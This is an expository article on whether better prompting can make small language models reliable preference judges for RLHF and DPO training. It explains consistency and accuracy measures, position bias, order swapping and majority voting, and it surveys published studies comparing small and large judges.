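# Whether better prompts can make small language models reliable preference judges

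## What a preference judge does and how its labels are measured

A preference judge is a language model that reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Developers record its choices as preference labels and use them to train other language models to give answers more like the preferred ones and less like the rejected ones. The best judges are large and costly to run. Can careful prompting alone (clear criteria, worked examples, room to reason, several votes instead of one) make a small, cheap model's labels good enough to replace the large model's?

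A single verdict costs very little. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on this kind of training, puts a human label at about a dollar or more and a label from a strong model at under a cent. But training takes many labels, and the Japanese project LLM-jp trained its 8-billion-parameter model on 154,561 preference pairs (*LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*, 2026). Many verdicts are also never used in training. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash scored four answers to each of 60,850 prompts, which yielded 12,204 usable pairs for the smaller of the project's two Cantonese models, or about one pair for every twenty scored answers. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), Liu, Zeng and colleagues gathered 40 million pairs, which would cost $400,000 to label once at a full cent each. They sent only part of the collection to judges and warned that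 labelling everything can cost too much even without humans.

*Codifying the Judge* (2026) notes that the cost of labelling grows in proportion to the number of pairs. The developer pays again whenever they change the criteria or sample new answers. In *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for judges of models that operate a computer, one pass over the test set cost about $100 with Claude Opus 4.8 and under $3 with the cheaper judges, which were also less accurate. Lambert observes that cheap AI labels made this kind of experiment possible for people who couldn't afford human labelling. A dependable small judge would make it affordable for more people and let everyone else relabel more often.

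### From one request to a trained model

Suppose a user asks how to get candle wax out of a tablecloth. One answer suggests hardening the wax with ice, scraping it off and ironing the rest into paper. The other is longer and starts with hot water. Often both come from the policy, the model that the labels will train, sampled twice. A program pastes the request and the two answers into a judge prompt such as this one:

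> Here are a request and two answers. Decide which answer is better overall, weighing correctness, clarity and completeness. Reply with a single letter: A for the first answer, B for the second, T if they are too close to separate.

This paraphrases a prompt in *Positive-Unlabeled Reinforcement Learning Distillation for On-Premise Small Models* (2026) that also gave the judge a correct answer to compare against. The simpler "Base" prompt in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) describes the model as an expert rater of summaries and instructs it to answer 1 or 2. The "Detailed" prompt in the same paper adds definitions of coherence, accuracy and coverage. Each of these written standards is called a criterion, and a set of criteria, often weighted, is called a rubric. A developer can also add few-shot examples to the prompt, which are already judged cases for the model to imitate.

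The method a program uses to get the verdict from the model is called a readout. The simplest readout parses the judge's letter from the generated text. Lee and colleagues instead used the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens "1" and "2", which gives a graded label such as 0.6 to 0.4. With either readout, the program stores the request, the chosen answer and the rejected answer.

The older way of using such records is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow requests. They then collect human comparisons and train a reward model on them, a second network that takes one answer and gives it a number. Finally they sample answers from the policy, score them with the reward model, and adjust the policy towards answers that score well, usually with a penalty for drifting far from where it started.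 The labels enter at the second step, through this loss, which training makes as small as it can:

loss = −log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) )

Here r is the reward model's score and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any difference in scores into a value between 0 and 1. If the reward model gives the ice answer 1.5 and the hot-water answer 0.5, the difference is 1, σ is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the judge wrongly chooses hot water, the same two scores produce a loss of 1.31. Because the formula treats every label as correct, training then pushes the reward model to rank the worse answer higher.

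Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, drops the reward model and trains the policy on the pairs themselves:

loss = −log σ( β × [ log( p(chosen) / q(chosen) ) − log( p(rejected) / q(rejected) ) ] )

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model, called the policy, against a frozen copy from before training, called the reference model. The loss falls as the policy raises the chosen answer's probability relative to the rejected one's, and the setting β controls how strongly training keeps the policy close to the reference model. In the DPO pipeline described in *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026), a policy built on the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 wrote eight answers to each of 32 prompts. A judge compared 382 pairs of these answers in both orders. The two verdicts agreed on 307 pairs, which became labels,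 with 240 used for training and 67 held back for testing.

When a model rather than people supplies the comparisons, the method is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a term from Anthropic's 2022 paper on Constitutional AI. The method caught on partly because it worked about as well as using human labels. When Lee and colleagues trained one summarising model on AI labels and another on human labels, human raters preferred each model's summaries half the time.

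### Choosing between two answers, or scoring each alone

A judge can also score each answer separately, and the program can then build pairs from the scores. The LLM-jp developers did this with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, which scored four answers per prompt from 1 to 10 for helpfulness. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers became a pair if the higher score was above 6, the scores differed by at least 2 points, and the longer answer was at most 1.5 times the length of the shorter. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) instead uses four scores, each from 1 to 5, for truthfulness, instruction following, honesty and helpfulness.

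Scoring four answers separately takes four calls, while comparing them in pairs takes six, or twelve if the judge sees each pair in both orders. Scoring also removes position bias, the tendency to favour whichever answer comes first (or second), and rules out circular verdicts in which X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X. But scores are coarse. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave two small OpenAI judges 29 pairs of good, closely matched answers. The average scores for the two sides differed by 0.19 points out of 10 for one judge and 0.36 for the other, too little to show a difference in quality, yet both judges still picked winners when asked to choose. The scores may not have captured real differences, or the forced choice may have produced preferences where there was no difference. For pairs this close, the second explanation seems at least as likely.

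### Five measures on ten pairs

"Reliable" covers several properties, and a judge can have some without the others. In an invented example, people have labelled the better answer, X or Y, in each of ten pairs. A small model judges each pair four times: with X first, again with the same prompt, with Y first, and with X first under a reworded instruction. The table records whether X or Y won, regardless of which letter the answer had in the prompt.

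| Pair | Human label | First call | Same call again | Order swapped | Instruction reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | X | X | X | X |
| 2 | X | X | X | X | X |
| 3 | X | X | X | X | X |
| 4 | X | X | X | Y | Y |
| 5 | X | Y | X | Y | Y |
| 6 | Y | Y | Y | Y | Y |
| 7 | Y | Y | Y | Y | Y |
| 8 | Y | Y | Y | Y | X |
| 9 | Y | X | X | Y | X |
| 10 | Y | X | X | X | X |

Repeat consistency is how often the judge gives the same verdict when asked exactly the same question again. Only the verdict on pair 5 changes, so repeat consistency is 9 out of 10. Verdicts can change because language models usually draw their output at random from a probability distribution. Setting the randomness to zero makes changes less frequent but doesn't quite eliminate them. With more than two calls per pair, Yagubyan uses the flip rate, which is the share of calls that differ from the most common verdict.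 If 43 calls in 50 favour X, the flip rate is 14%.

Order consistency is how often the same answer wins after the two change places. Here it is 8 out of 10. In pairs 4 and 9 the judge picked whichever answer came first, which looks like position bias but might be chance. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) points out that a swap test picks up both position bias and the judge's randomness, so a low order consistency is hard to interpret without knowing the repeat consistency.

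Wording consistency is how often the verdict stays the same when the instruction is reworded without changing its meaning. It is also 8 out of 10, because the verdicts on pairs 4 and 8 change. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) corrects for randomness by subtracting repeat consistency from wording consistency. For this judge the result is 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1, so rewording alone lowers agreement by 0.1. *JudgeSense* does not interpret the result when repeat consistency is under 0.90, because a judge that already contradicts itself has little agreement left to lose and can appear insensitive to wording.

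Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match a trusted label. The first call matches the human labels on 7 of 10 pairs, so its accuracy is 70%. The labels might come from people, a benchmark's answer key or a stronger model, and readers need to know which to interpret the figure. When the labels come from people, disagreement among them puts a practical limit on accuracy. Lee and colleagues cite an estimate that the people who labelled their summaries agreed with one another 73 to 77% of the time, so a judge with 78% accuracy on that data has little room to improve.

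Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for luck:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The people chose X five times in ten and the judge six times, so chance would produce agreement of 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5. Kappa is then (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4, on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Yagubyan's two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, agreed with each other on 76% of questions, but their kappa was only 0.51.

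On the same ten pairs, a judge that always answers "A" has a repeat consistency and a wording consistency of 10 out of 10. Its order consistency is zero, because the winner changes with every swap. It matches the human label on 5 of the 10 pairs, and its kappa is 0. If people had preferred X in eight of the pairs, it would have matched 80% of the labels with X shown first, but its kappa would still have been 0. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version of their benchmark partly because it put the correct answer first in every pair, which made a judge that always says "A" indistinguishable from a perfect one. The new version shows each pair in both orders, and the same judge scores 0.500.

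The table also contains two kinds of mistake. In pair 5 the judge was wrong on the first call and right when asked the same question again. This is random error, and more votes can correct it if the judge is right more often than not (here it was wrong on three of four calls, so it may not be). In pair 10 the judge was wrong on all four calls. This is systematic error, and repeating the question will not expose it. If the developer keeps only the eight pairs whose verdict stayed the same after the swap, six of those labels are right, so accuracy rises from 70% to 75%. The noise rate (the share of labels that point the wrong way) is still 25%, and pair 10 is one of the wrong labels that remain. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy with little bias, while AI labels have little noise and more bias. If so, it is easier to make an AI judge consistent than to remove its bias.

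### What counts as small, and what counts as prompting

Researchers call a judge small because of its parameter count or its price. Parameter counts work for open models. The panel in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) ranges from OLMo 3 with 7 billion parameters to a version of Llama 3 with 70 billion. But the listed size can be misleading even for open models. Llama 4 Scout appears as a 17-billion-parameter model because only 17 billion of its roughly 109 billion parameters are active for each token. Companies rarely publish the size of their commercial models, so researchers have to go by price instead. *DIAL* (2026) includes Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-4.1 nano among its 22 judges, all from the cheap end of their makers' ranges. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) uses GPT-5 nano, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5, which belong to one family but have different prices.

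The relevant price is per finished label. If a judge costs a twentieth as much per call as the strong model and is asked five times in each of the two response orders, its ten calls cost half as much as one verdict from the strong model.

For a judge, prompt engineering includes any method that leaves the model's weights unchanged and reads only its output. Such methods include adding criteria or examples, requesting reasoning, swapping the order of the responses, and taking majority votes. Using the probabilities of the verdict tokens also qualifies because they are part of the output, although not every commercial service returns them. Prompt engineering excludes further training, reading a verdict from the model's internal activations, and the approach of *Codifying the Judge*, in which a language model writes 80 short programs once and the programs then do the labelling.

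### Three meanings of "replace"

The claim that a small judge can replace a strong one may mean that the two give the same labels. This is the easiest claim to test, because it needs no human labelers, but it is also the weakest. If the small judge agrees with the strong one on 90% of pairs, and the strong one matches human labels on 75%, the small judge's own accuracy could be anywhere from 65% to 85%. Agreement between judges can also reflect mistakes they share. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five models judge 4,000 pairs on which people had voted. The models disagreed with the human vote on the same pairs far more often than independent judges would. Each pair had only one vote, so some of these disagreements may be the voter's mistakes rather than the models'.

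The claim may instead be that the small judge matches human labels as often as the strong judge does. This test can give a different result, because two judges that each match 75% of human labels may agree with each other on as few as half the pairs if they make errors on different pairs.

The claim may instead be that training on the small judge's labels produces an equally good model. This is what a developer ultimately wants, and label accuracy is an imperfect guide to it. In Lee and colleagues' summarisation task, the smallest version of Google's PaLM 2 matched human labels much less often than the largest. Yet people preferred the model trained on its labels to the untrained baseline 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the model trained on the largest version's labels, and the difference was not statistically significant. This claim also takes the most work to test, because each judge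 needs its own training run and someone has to compare the resulting models. Researchers often use another model judge for this comparison, as *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) does with GPT-4.1. If the judge that made the labels and the judge that grades the result both favour, say, long answers, the trained model will learn to write longer answers and the grader will score them more highly.

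## How far small judges fall short of large ones

Lee and colleagues measured the effects of judge prompts and judge size in the same study. Their 2023 experiments used PaLM 2, a family of Google models that newer ones have long surpassed, so the accuracies are out of date. The comparison is still useful because few later studies vary both the prompt and the size of the judge.

The test data came from three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful replies and giving harmless replies. Each task had 3,000 to 4,000 pairs with human labels. For the summaries, Lee and colleagues kept only pairs on which the human labeller was highly confident, which makes that task easier than ordinary labelling. They ran the judge on every pair in both orders and averaged the two sets of probabilities into one label. The table shows how often labels from the largest model, PaLM 2 L, matched the human ones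 under six of the eleven prompts.

| Prompt given to PaLM 2 L | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 76.1% | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Base, two examples | 75.7% | 66.8% | 72.1% |
| Base, reasoning first | 77.5% | 69.1% | 70.6% |
| Detailed | 77.4% | 67.6% | 70.1% |
| Detailed, reasoning first | 78.0% | 67.8% | 70.1% |
| Detailed, eight examples | 69.8% | not run | not run |

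The best prompt beat the plainest one by 1.9 points on summaries and 1.3 on helpfulness. For harmlessness, the gain is 1.7 points in the paper's text but 2.7 in its table, which shows a rise from 69.4% to 72.1%. A different prompt did best on each task. With about 3,000 pairs, sampling error on each figure is around 0.8 points, and picking the best of eleven prompts on the same data slightly inflates the winner's score, so the true gains may be smaller. The largest effect in the table is a drop of more than seven points when eight examples were added to the detailed prompt.

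Changing the size of the judge had a much larger effect. Lee and colleagues ran this comparison on summaries only.

| Judge | Matches human label | Picks the same position in both orders | Position it favours in those pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 L | 78.0% | 18% | First (94%) |
| PaLM 2 S | 73.8% | 21% | Second (91%) |
| PaLM 2 XS | 62.7% | 56% | Second (99%) |

The extra-small model scored 15.3 points lower than the large one, a gap about eight times the gain from the best prompt. The experiment doesn't show whether prompting can close this gap, because Lee and colleagues varied the prompts only on the large model. They gave the extra-small model the detailed prompt with reasoning, which had worked best for the large one, and didn't run the test that matters most here, comparing several prompts on the small judge. Reasoning might have helped the extra-small model more than it helped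 the large one, or it might have made the smaller model worse.

Lee and colleagues suggest that position bias explains part of the gap, and a rough calculation supports them. Suppose the averaged label is right only half the time when the judge picks the same position in both orders. To reach 62.7% overall, XS must then be right on about 79% of the remaining pairs, compared with 84% for L, which shrinks the gap from 15 points to five. The comparison favors XS, since the 44% of pairs on which it chose the same answer in both orders were probably the easiest. Still, position bias seems to account for much of the gap.

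### The gap with newer models

*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison on preference pairs, testing 21 open models on the same 11,765 pairs from 17 public datasets. Within Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, accuracy rose from 47.9% with 0.8 billion parameters to 59.3% with 2 billion, 63.8% with 4 billion, 66.7% with 9 billion and 70.8% with 27 billion. It rose no further in the versions with 122 and 397 billion parameters, which both scored about 69%. The best of all 21 judges, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters and scored 72.7%.

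On these figures, a 9-billion-parameter judge is six points behind the best model and a 27-billion-parameter judge is only two points behind. Some caution is needed because the trusted labels mix human votes, AI verdicts and benchmark answer keys. Each judge also saw each pair in only one order, so position bias lowers the scores of the models that have the most of it. Cao and colleagues used Qwen3.5-27B to screen the pairs, which may have helped that model. Unreadable verdicts count as errors, which is one way a judge can score below 50%.

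In the same paper, Cao and colleagues ran a version of the test that Lee and colleagues did not run. They wrote rubrics of six criteria, chosen with the help of about 35,000 labelled pairs, and gave them to judges of different sizes. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen gained 3.0 points and the 27-billion-parameter one gained 2.5, so the gap between them narrowed from 7.0 points to 6.5. The 9-billion-parameter model gained only 1.4 and fell further behind the 27-billion-parameter one. With its rubric, the 4-billion-parameter model did about as well as the 9-billion-parameter model without one. A rubric can therefore make up for one step in model size, but it does not let a small model replace the strongest judges.

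Small judges look much better when the task is checking an answer against a key. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters as judges. They graded answers that Qwen2.5-32B and LLaMA-3.1-8B had given to questions from eight datasets in mathematics, science and general reasoning. LLaMA-3.1-8B was also one of the judges. Each judge saw the question, the correct answer and the model's attempt, and labelled the attempt correct or incorrect. The trusted labels came from a program that compared final answers. Each judge gave 64,824 verdicts per setting.

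When replies were limited to ten tokens, Microsoft's Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, was right 89.6% of the time, and Phi-4-mini, with 3.8 billion, was right 88.2% of the time. In the Qwen3 family, accuracy rose from 67.9% at 0.6 billion parameters to 84.1% at 1.7 billion, 87.6% at 4 billion and 89.5% at 14 billion. Above about 4 billion parameters, size made little difference in these two families.

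Part of that near-tie may come from the test. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage, six judges with 4 to 14 billion parameters all scored between 79.2% and 79.8% when they had room to reason. Laddha and colleagues attribute the low scores to the common sense that the task demands, but the judges were shown the correct answer. Such tight clustering could also mean that the grading program mislabelled a fair number of attempts, which would hide differences between the best judges.

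The larger problem is that checking an answer against a key differs from preferring one good answer to another. Laddha and colleagues also had the judges score 1,600 summaries from 1 to 5, then compared the scores with those of human experts using Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores put everything in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. On this task the gap between small and large judges reappeared. The smallest Qwen3 model scored 0.05, the 1.7-billion-parameter model 0.22, the 4-billion model 0.43 and the 14-billion model 0.49. Phi-4-mini, which had trailed Phi-4 by 1.3 points at checking, scored 0.38 against Phi-4's 0.52. On a third task, rating 80 conversations, Phi-4 dropped from first place to ninth.

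Laddha and colleagues conclude that reliable automated evaluation does not need large proprietary models. Their evidence supports this for checking answers against an answer key. They tested no proprietary judge, and two large open models supplied the reference scores for the conversation task, so the study can't show how far the best small judge falls short of a strong one on open-ended preferences.

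*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) comes closest to repeating the old comparison of prompts and models with current systems. It compares three levels of prompt detail across ten reasoning models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and a 27-billion-parameter Qwen. The tasks were rating how positive or toxic a sentence is and checking answers against a key. The choice of model affected the verdicts more than any other design choice in both kinds of task. That agrees with the PaLM 2 result, although none of these tasks involves judging preferences and none of the models is as small as the 4-billion-parameter models above.

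### Verdicts that change when the question is repeated

An accuracy figure doesn't show how a judge fails. Its verdicts may be partly random. Yagubyan measured this by asking GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini to compare each of his 29 closely matched pairs 50 times. On average, the verdict flipped in 13.6% of calls.

The average does not describe the typical pair well. The median flip rate was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other. GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict all 50 times on eight pairs, and GPT-4.1-mini did so on ten. But each judge also had eight pairs with a flip rate above 20%, mostly in coding, writing and reasoning. The highest rate was 56%, and rates above 50% were possible because the judge could also declare a tie. Setting the temperature (which controls the randomness of the model's output) to zero cut the average to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

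These calls were not quite identical, however, because Yagubyan shuffled the order of the two answers from call to call. A judge that always picked the first answer would have a flip rate near 50% without any randomness in its behaviour, so some of the 13.6% is probably position bias. Yagubyan attributes the flips that remain at temperature zero to small numerical variations in OpenAI's service, but one of GPT-4.1-mini's pairs still flipped half the time, which a pure position preference would also produce. His separate estimate of position bias is also hard to interpret. GPT-4o-mini favoured answer A on 72% of the questions, but it had also written the A answers, so it may have been favouring its own style.

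The study shows that instability can be concentrated in a minority of pairs. Because it included no large judge, it isn't evidence that small judges flip more often than large ones.

### Close pairs and distant pairs

*Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) compares small and large judges on texts whose quality people had already rated. The texts were 200 school reading passages that teachers had compared for ease of understanding and 200 student essays graded from 1 to 6. The judges were a smaller and a larger model from each of three families: GPT-5.4 nano and mini, Ministral 3 with 3 and 14 billion parameters, and Gemma 3 with 4 and 12 billion. Each judge saw every pair in both orders.

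All six judges were less consistent on close pairs than on distant ones. On the reading passages, GPT-5.4 mini chose the same text after the order was swapped in 96% of the pairs that teachers had placed furthest apart, but in only 66% of the closest pairs. The larger Gemma did so in 96% of the furthest pairs and 57% of the closest, and the smaller Gemma in only 46% and 9%, respectively. Whenever the smaller Gemma's two verdicts conflicted, it had chosen the first text both times.

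Brocai and Becker argue that much of this inconsistency does little damage to a ranking. Their argument uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every text a hidden strength θ and sets the probability that text i beats text j to

P(i beats j) = σ(θᵢ − θⱼ)

where σ is the same sigmoid function as in the reward model's loss. If the strengths differ by 0.1, the stronger text should win 52% of comparisons. If they differ by 3, it should win 95%. Reversing a verdict changes the log-likelihood of the data by exactly the difference in strength, because log σ(Δ) − log σ(−Δ) = Δ. A reversal on the close pair thus costs 0.1 and one on the distant pair costs 3. Errors on close pairs tend to cancel when a text takes part in many comparisons, while errors on distant pairs tend to push its score the same way each time.

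The rankings support this surprisingly well. The smaller Gemma gave the same verdict in 22% of all reading pairs, yet its ranking correlated with the teachers' at 0.68. GPT-5.4 nano gave the same verdict in 78%, and its ranking correlated at 0.69. Across the twelve combinations of judge and dataset, consistency on distant pairs correlated with ranking accuracy at 0.90. Overall consistency correlated with it at 0.56, which could be chance with only twelve points.

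The effect of size was mixed. The larger model in each family ranked the reading passages better, and the difference was large for Gemma (0.83 against 0.68). On the essays, the two GPT models tied, and the smaller Ministral model did at least as well as the larger one.

Errors matter more in preference labelling than in ranking school texts, because a ranking pools many comparisons of each text, while a preference label often rests on one. The two answers also tend to come from the same policy, so close pairs are common. A wrong label on a near-tie may do little harm, but nothing in the training data marks it as less certain than other labels. Even so, low order consistency doesn't necessarily mean the judge is bad, especially if most of the pairs are close.

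### Scores that are stable and wrong

A judge can also fail in the opposite way, by scoring consistently but disagreeing with people. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) tested two small open models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on 300 answers to 100 questions. Nine people scored each answer from 0 to 100. Each model then scored each answer three times, using one rubric that described each range of scores.

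LLaMA gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen did so for 92.3%. The Pearson correlation between their scores and the average human score, which measures how closely the two follow a straight line, was only 0.275 for LLaMA and 0.340 for Qwen. So the more consistent model agreed less with people. LLaMA's scores were also 23 points too high on average, and Qwen's were 9.5 points too high.

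For preference labels, the inflated scores matter less than the weak correlations. A judge that adds 23 points to every score still gives the better answer the higher score. A weak correlation means the judge often ranks answers differently from people. LLaMA's correlation with the human scores was 0.59 on factual questions but 0.03 on mathematics, where Qwen's was 0.51. The two judges correlated with each other at 0.53, more than either did with the human scores, which suggests that they shared some of their mistakes.

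Tiwari's setting is unusual. The answers came from a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, tiny by current standards, and half of them were under 80 characters long. A modern policy writes very different text. The nine people's ratings had an average correlation of 0.967, which is remarkably high for judgements of quality and raises the question of how independent the ratings were. Tiwari doesn't report the judges' temperature, and at a low setting near-perfect repetition would be unremarkable. The exact correlations may not carry over to other data. These limitations matter much less for the finding that a judge can be consistent without being accurate, which holds here by a wide margin.

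Large models make stable errors too. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) reports that three models agreed with human choices about 70% of the time and with each other about 80%. People preferred the second answer in almost exactly half the pairs, but all three models chose it more often. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a far larger model than the ones Tiwari tested, had the strongest bias and chose the second answer over 60% of the time. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, twelve judges kept their verdict in only 64.8% of comparisons on average when the two answers swapped places. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA-3.1-8B, favoured the first answer most strongly. But ten of the twelve judges chose the longer answer more often than people did, and GPT-5 favoured answers from GPT-4, an older model in the same family, by 11 points.

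Larger judges seem less prone to some of these biases. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters as judges. Among those that wrote out their verdicts, the larger ones were harder to mislead with irrelevant features. Since these judges had extra training, the result may not hold for models that are only prompted.

A prompt can also change whether a judge tends to wrongly accept or wrongly reject answers. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's answer-checking task, detailed prompts reduced wrong acceptances as a share of all errors by 28.9 percentage points but barely changed overall accuracy. When Laddha and colleagues told their judges to be lenient, LLaMA-3.1-8B's accuracy fell by ten points, while the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3's hardly changed. Qwen3-4B improved by two points, so small size alone doesn't explain LLaMA's drop.

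### Why repetition fixes only random error

Yagubyan also measured how quickly majority voting reduces random error. A single call matched the majority of all 50 calls 86.6% of the time. Three calls raised this to about 90% and eleven to 95%. On the less stable half of the pairs, even 50 calls were too few to reach 95%. These figures measure agreement with the judge's own most common verdict, not with human labels.

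Adding different judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Laddha and colleagues express this with a formula for the variance of a panel's average error:

variance = ε(1 − ε) / K × [1 + (K − 1)ρ]

Here K is the number of judges, ε is the error rate of each and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If ρ is 0, three judges have a third of the variance of one. If ρ is 1, three judges are no better than one. Laddha and colleagues formed ten panels of three from their five best judges. The best panel scored 89.61%, only 0.06 points above Phi-4 alone, because the judges shared most of their errors.

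In a hypothetical example that combines the two kinds of error, a judge labels 100 pairs. Each call has a 70% chance of picking the better answer on 75 of the pairs and a 30% chance on the other 25, so one call per pair gives an expected accuracy of 60%. A majority vote of eleven independent calls is right 92% of the time on the first group and 8% of the time on the second, which raises expected accuracy to 71%. More calls bring it closer to 75% but never above. To go higher, the developer has to change the prompt or the model so that the judge favours the better answer on some of the remaining 25 pairs.

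## Swapping the order, repeated sampling and combining votes

A developer can try to get better labels from a small judge by making more calls without changing the instructions. The developer can use the extra calls to show the answers in the opposite order, repeat the same question, ask other models, or send doubtful pairs to a stronger judge. Each procedure removes a different kind of error, so success with one is weak evidence that the others will work.

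### Judging both orders

To swap the order, the program calls the model twice, once with answer X first and once with answer Y first, then matches the letter chosen in each call to the answer it stood for. If both calls choose the same answer, that answer is labeled as preferred. If they conflict, the developer either averages the two verdicts, as Lee and colleagues did, or discards the pair.

Position bias tends to be stronger in small judges, so they have the most to gain from swapping the order. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured both repetition and swapping on JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs. Individual runs of Qwen 3 8B matched its majority verdict 98.7% of the time, but swapping the order changed its verdict on 36.7% of pairs. Swapping changed 16.4% of verdicts for Claude Haiku 4.5, 8.5% for the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 2.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

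Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, describe a biased judge with an extended Bradley–Terry model:

P(first answer wins) = σ( γ × (quality of first − quality of second) + β )

Here γ is the judge's sensitivity, meaning how strongly a difference in quality affects its verdict, and β is its bias towards the first position. If a judge picks the first of two equally good answers 90% of the time, β is about 2.2. On a pair where the quality term is 1, the judge would choose the better answer 73% of the time without position bias. With this bias, it chooses the better answer 96% of the time when that answer comes first and 23% when it comes second.

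Averaging the two orders gives 60%. This removes the bias towards the first position, but the label is closer to 50% than the 73% an unbiased judge would have produced. Liu and colleagues show that for answers of nearly equal quality, averaging multiplies the apparent sensitivity by 1 − D², where D is the probability of choosing the first of two equal answers minus the probability of choosing the second. D is 0.8 for this judge, so its apparent sensitivity falls to 36% of the true value.

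The developer can instead discard conflicts. If the two calls are independent, both pick the better answer 22% of the time and the worse one 3% of the time, so the developer keeps a quarter of such pairs, and 88% of the kept labels are right. With an unbiased judge, the developer would keep 61% of them, also with 88% right. In this model β cancels out of the odds that a kept label is correct, so position bias reduces the number of pairs kept but not the accuracy of their labels. That favours discarding when new answers are easy to generate. However, close pairs conflict most often, so the remaining training data over-represents easy ones.

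Liu and colleagues propose estimating β for each judge from many comparisons, together with its preferences for long answers and for answers from its own model family. Across four datasets, including position in the model reduced prediction error on held-out data (log loss) by 14 to 23%. On three of the four datasets, it also changed which three judges a developer would drop for low sensitivity. Llama 4 Scout's fitted sensitivity rose from 0.36 to 0.67. But DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B chose the first answer in more than 99% of swapped judgements, and its sensitivity was still zero after the adjustment.

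OSCAR estimates the quality of whole models rather than single answers, so it can't correct an individual preference label. It is more useful for choosing the judge. A developer who screens small judges by how sharply they separate good models from bad ones could reject a judge whose main fault is position bias, which swapping the order of the answers can partly remove.

### The arithmetic of repeated votes

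Suppose a judge is right 65% of the time on every pair, and each call is independent of the others. A majority of five votes is right when at least three are:

0.65⁵ + 5 × 0.65⁴ × 0.35 + 10 × 0.65³ × 0.35² = 0.116 + 0.312 + 0.336 ≈ 0.76

If a judge has a 65% chance of being right on every pair and its votes are independent, the majority of three votes would be right 72% of the time, and the majority of eleven 85%. But if the judge is always wrong on the same 35% of pairs and right on the rest, its accuracy stays at 65% however many votes are combined.

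Telling these two judges apart takes a second call per pair. The first judge would give the same verdict twice on only 0.65² + 0.35² = 54.5% of pairs, and the second on all of them. A developer can therefore test a judge by calling it twice on a few hundred pairs before paying for five votes on every pair. Tiwari averaged three scores for each answer, but LLaMA-3-8B gave the same score so consistently that the average nearly always equaled the first score.

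### Eight scores instead of one

*An Empirical Investigation of Practical LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques on RewardBench 2* (Lail, 2026) tests most directly whether repetition helps small judges more than large ones. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) introduced *RewardBench 2* as a harder successor to RewardBench, and models score about 20 points lower on it on average. Lail used 1,753 of its items, covering factuality, relevance to the question, mathematics, precise formatting instructions and safety. Each item has a request and four answers, one of them correct.

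The judges were GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.4 nano, which cost $2.50, $0.75 and $0.20 per million input tokens, respectively. Each judge saw one answer at a time, wrote a short explanation and gave a score from 1 to 10. Lail requested up to eight scores per answer at temperature 1.0 and averaged them. An item counted as correct only if the right answer had the highest average.

| Judge | One score | Two scores | Three scores | Five scores | Eight scores |
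|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 52.3% | 60.8% | 65.4% | 69.6% | 71.4% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 64.8% | 73.0% | 74.8% | 77.1% | 79.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.7% | 77.3% | 78.4% | 80.1% | 81.5% |

With eight scores, mini's gap to the full model shrank from 6.9 points to 2.3, and nano's from 19.4 to 10.1. Eight scores from mini beat a single score from the full model at 1.2 times the price, and eight from nano roughly matched it at 0.4 times the price. Eight scores from the full model cost only five times as much as one, because the service charges for the input once when a program requests several replies together.

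With eight scores, nano still trailed the full model by 18.8 points on factuality and 13.7 on mathematics, but by only 4.5 on safety and 2.3 on formatting instructions. This is the pattern to expect if nano lacks knowledge and mathematical skill that resampling cannot supply. Even the full model got fewer than half of the formatting items right.

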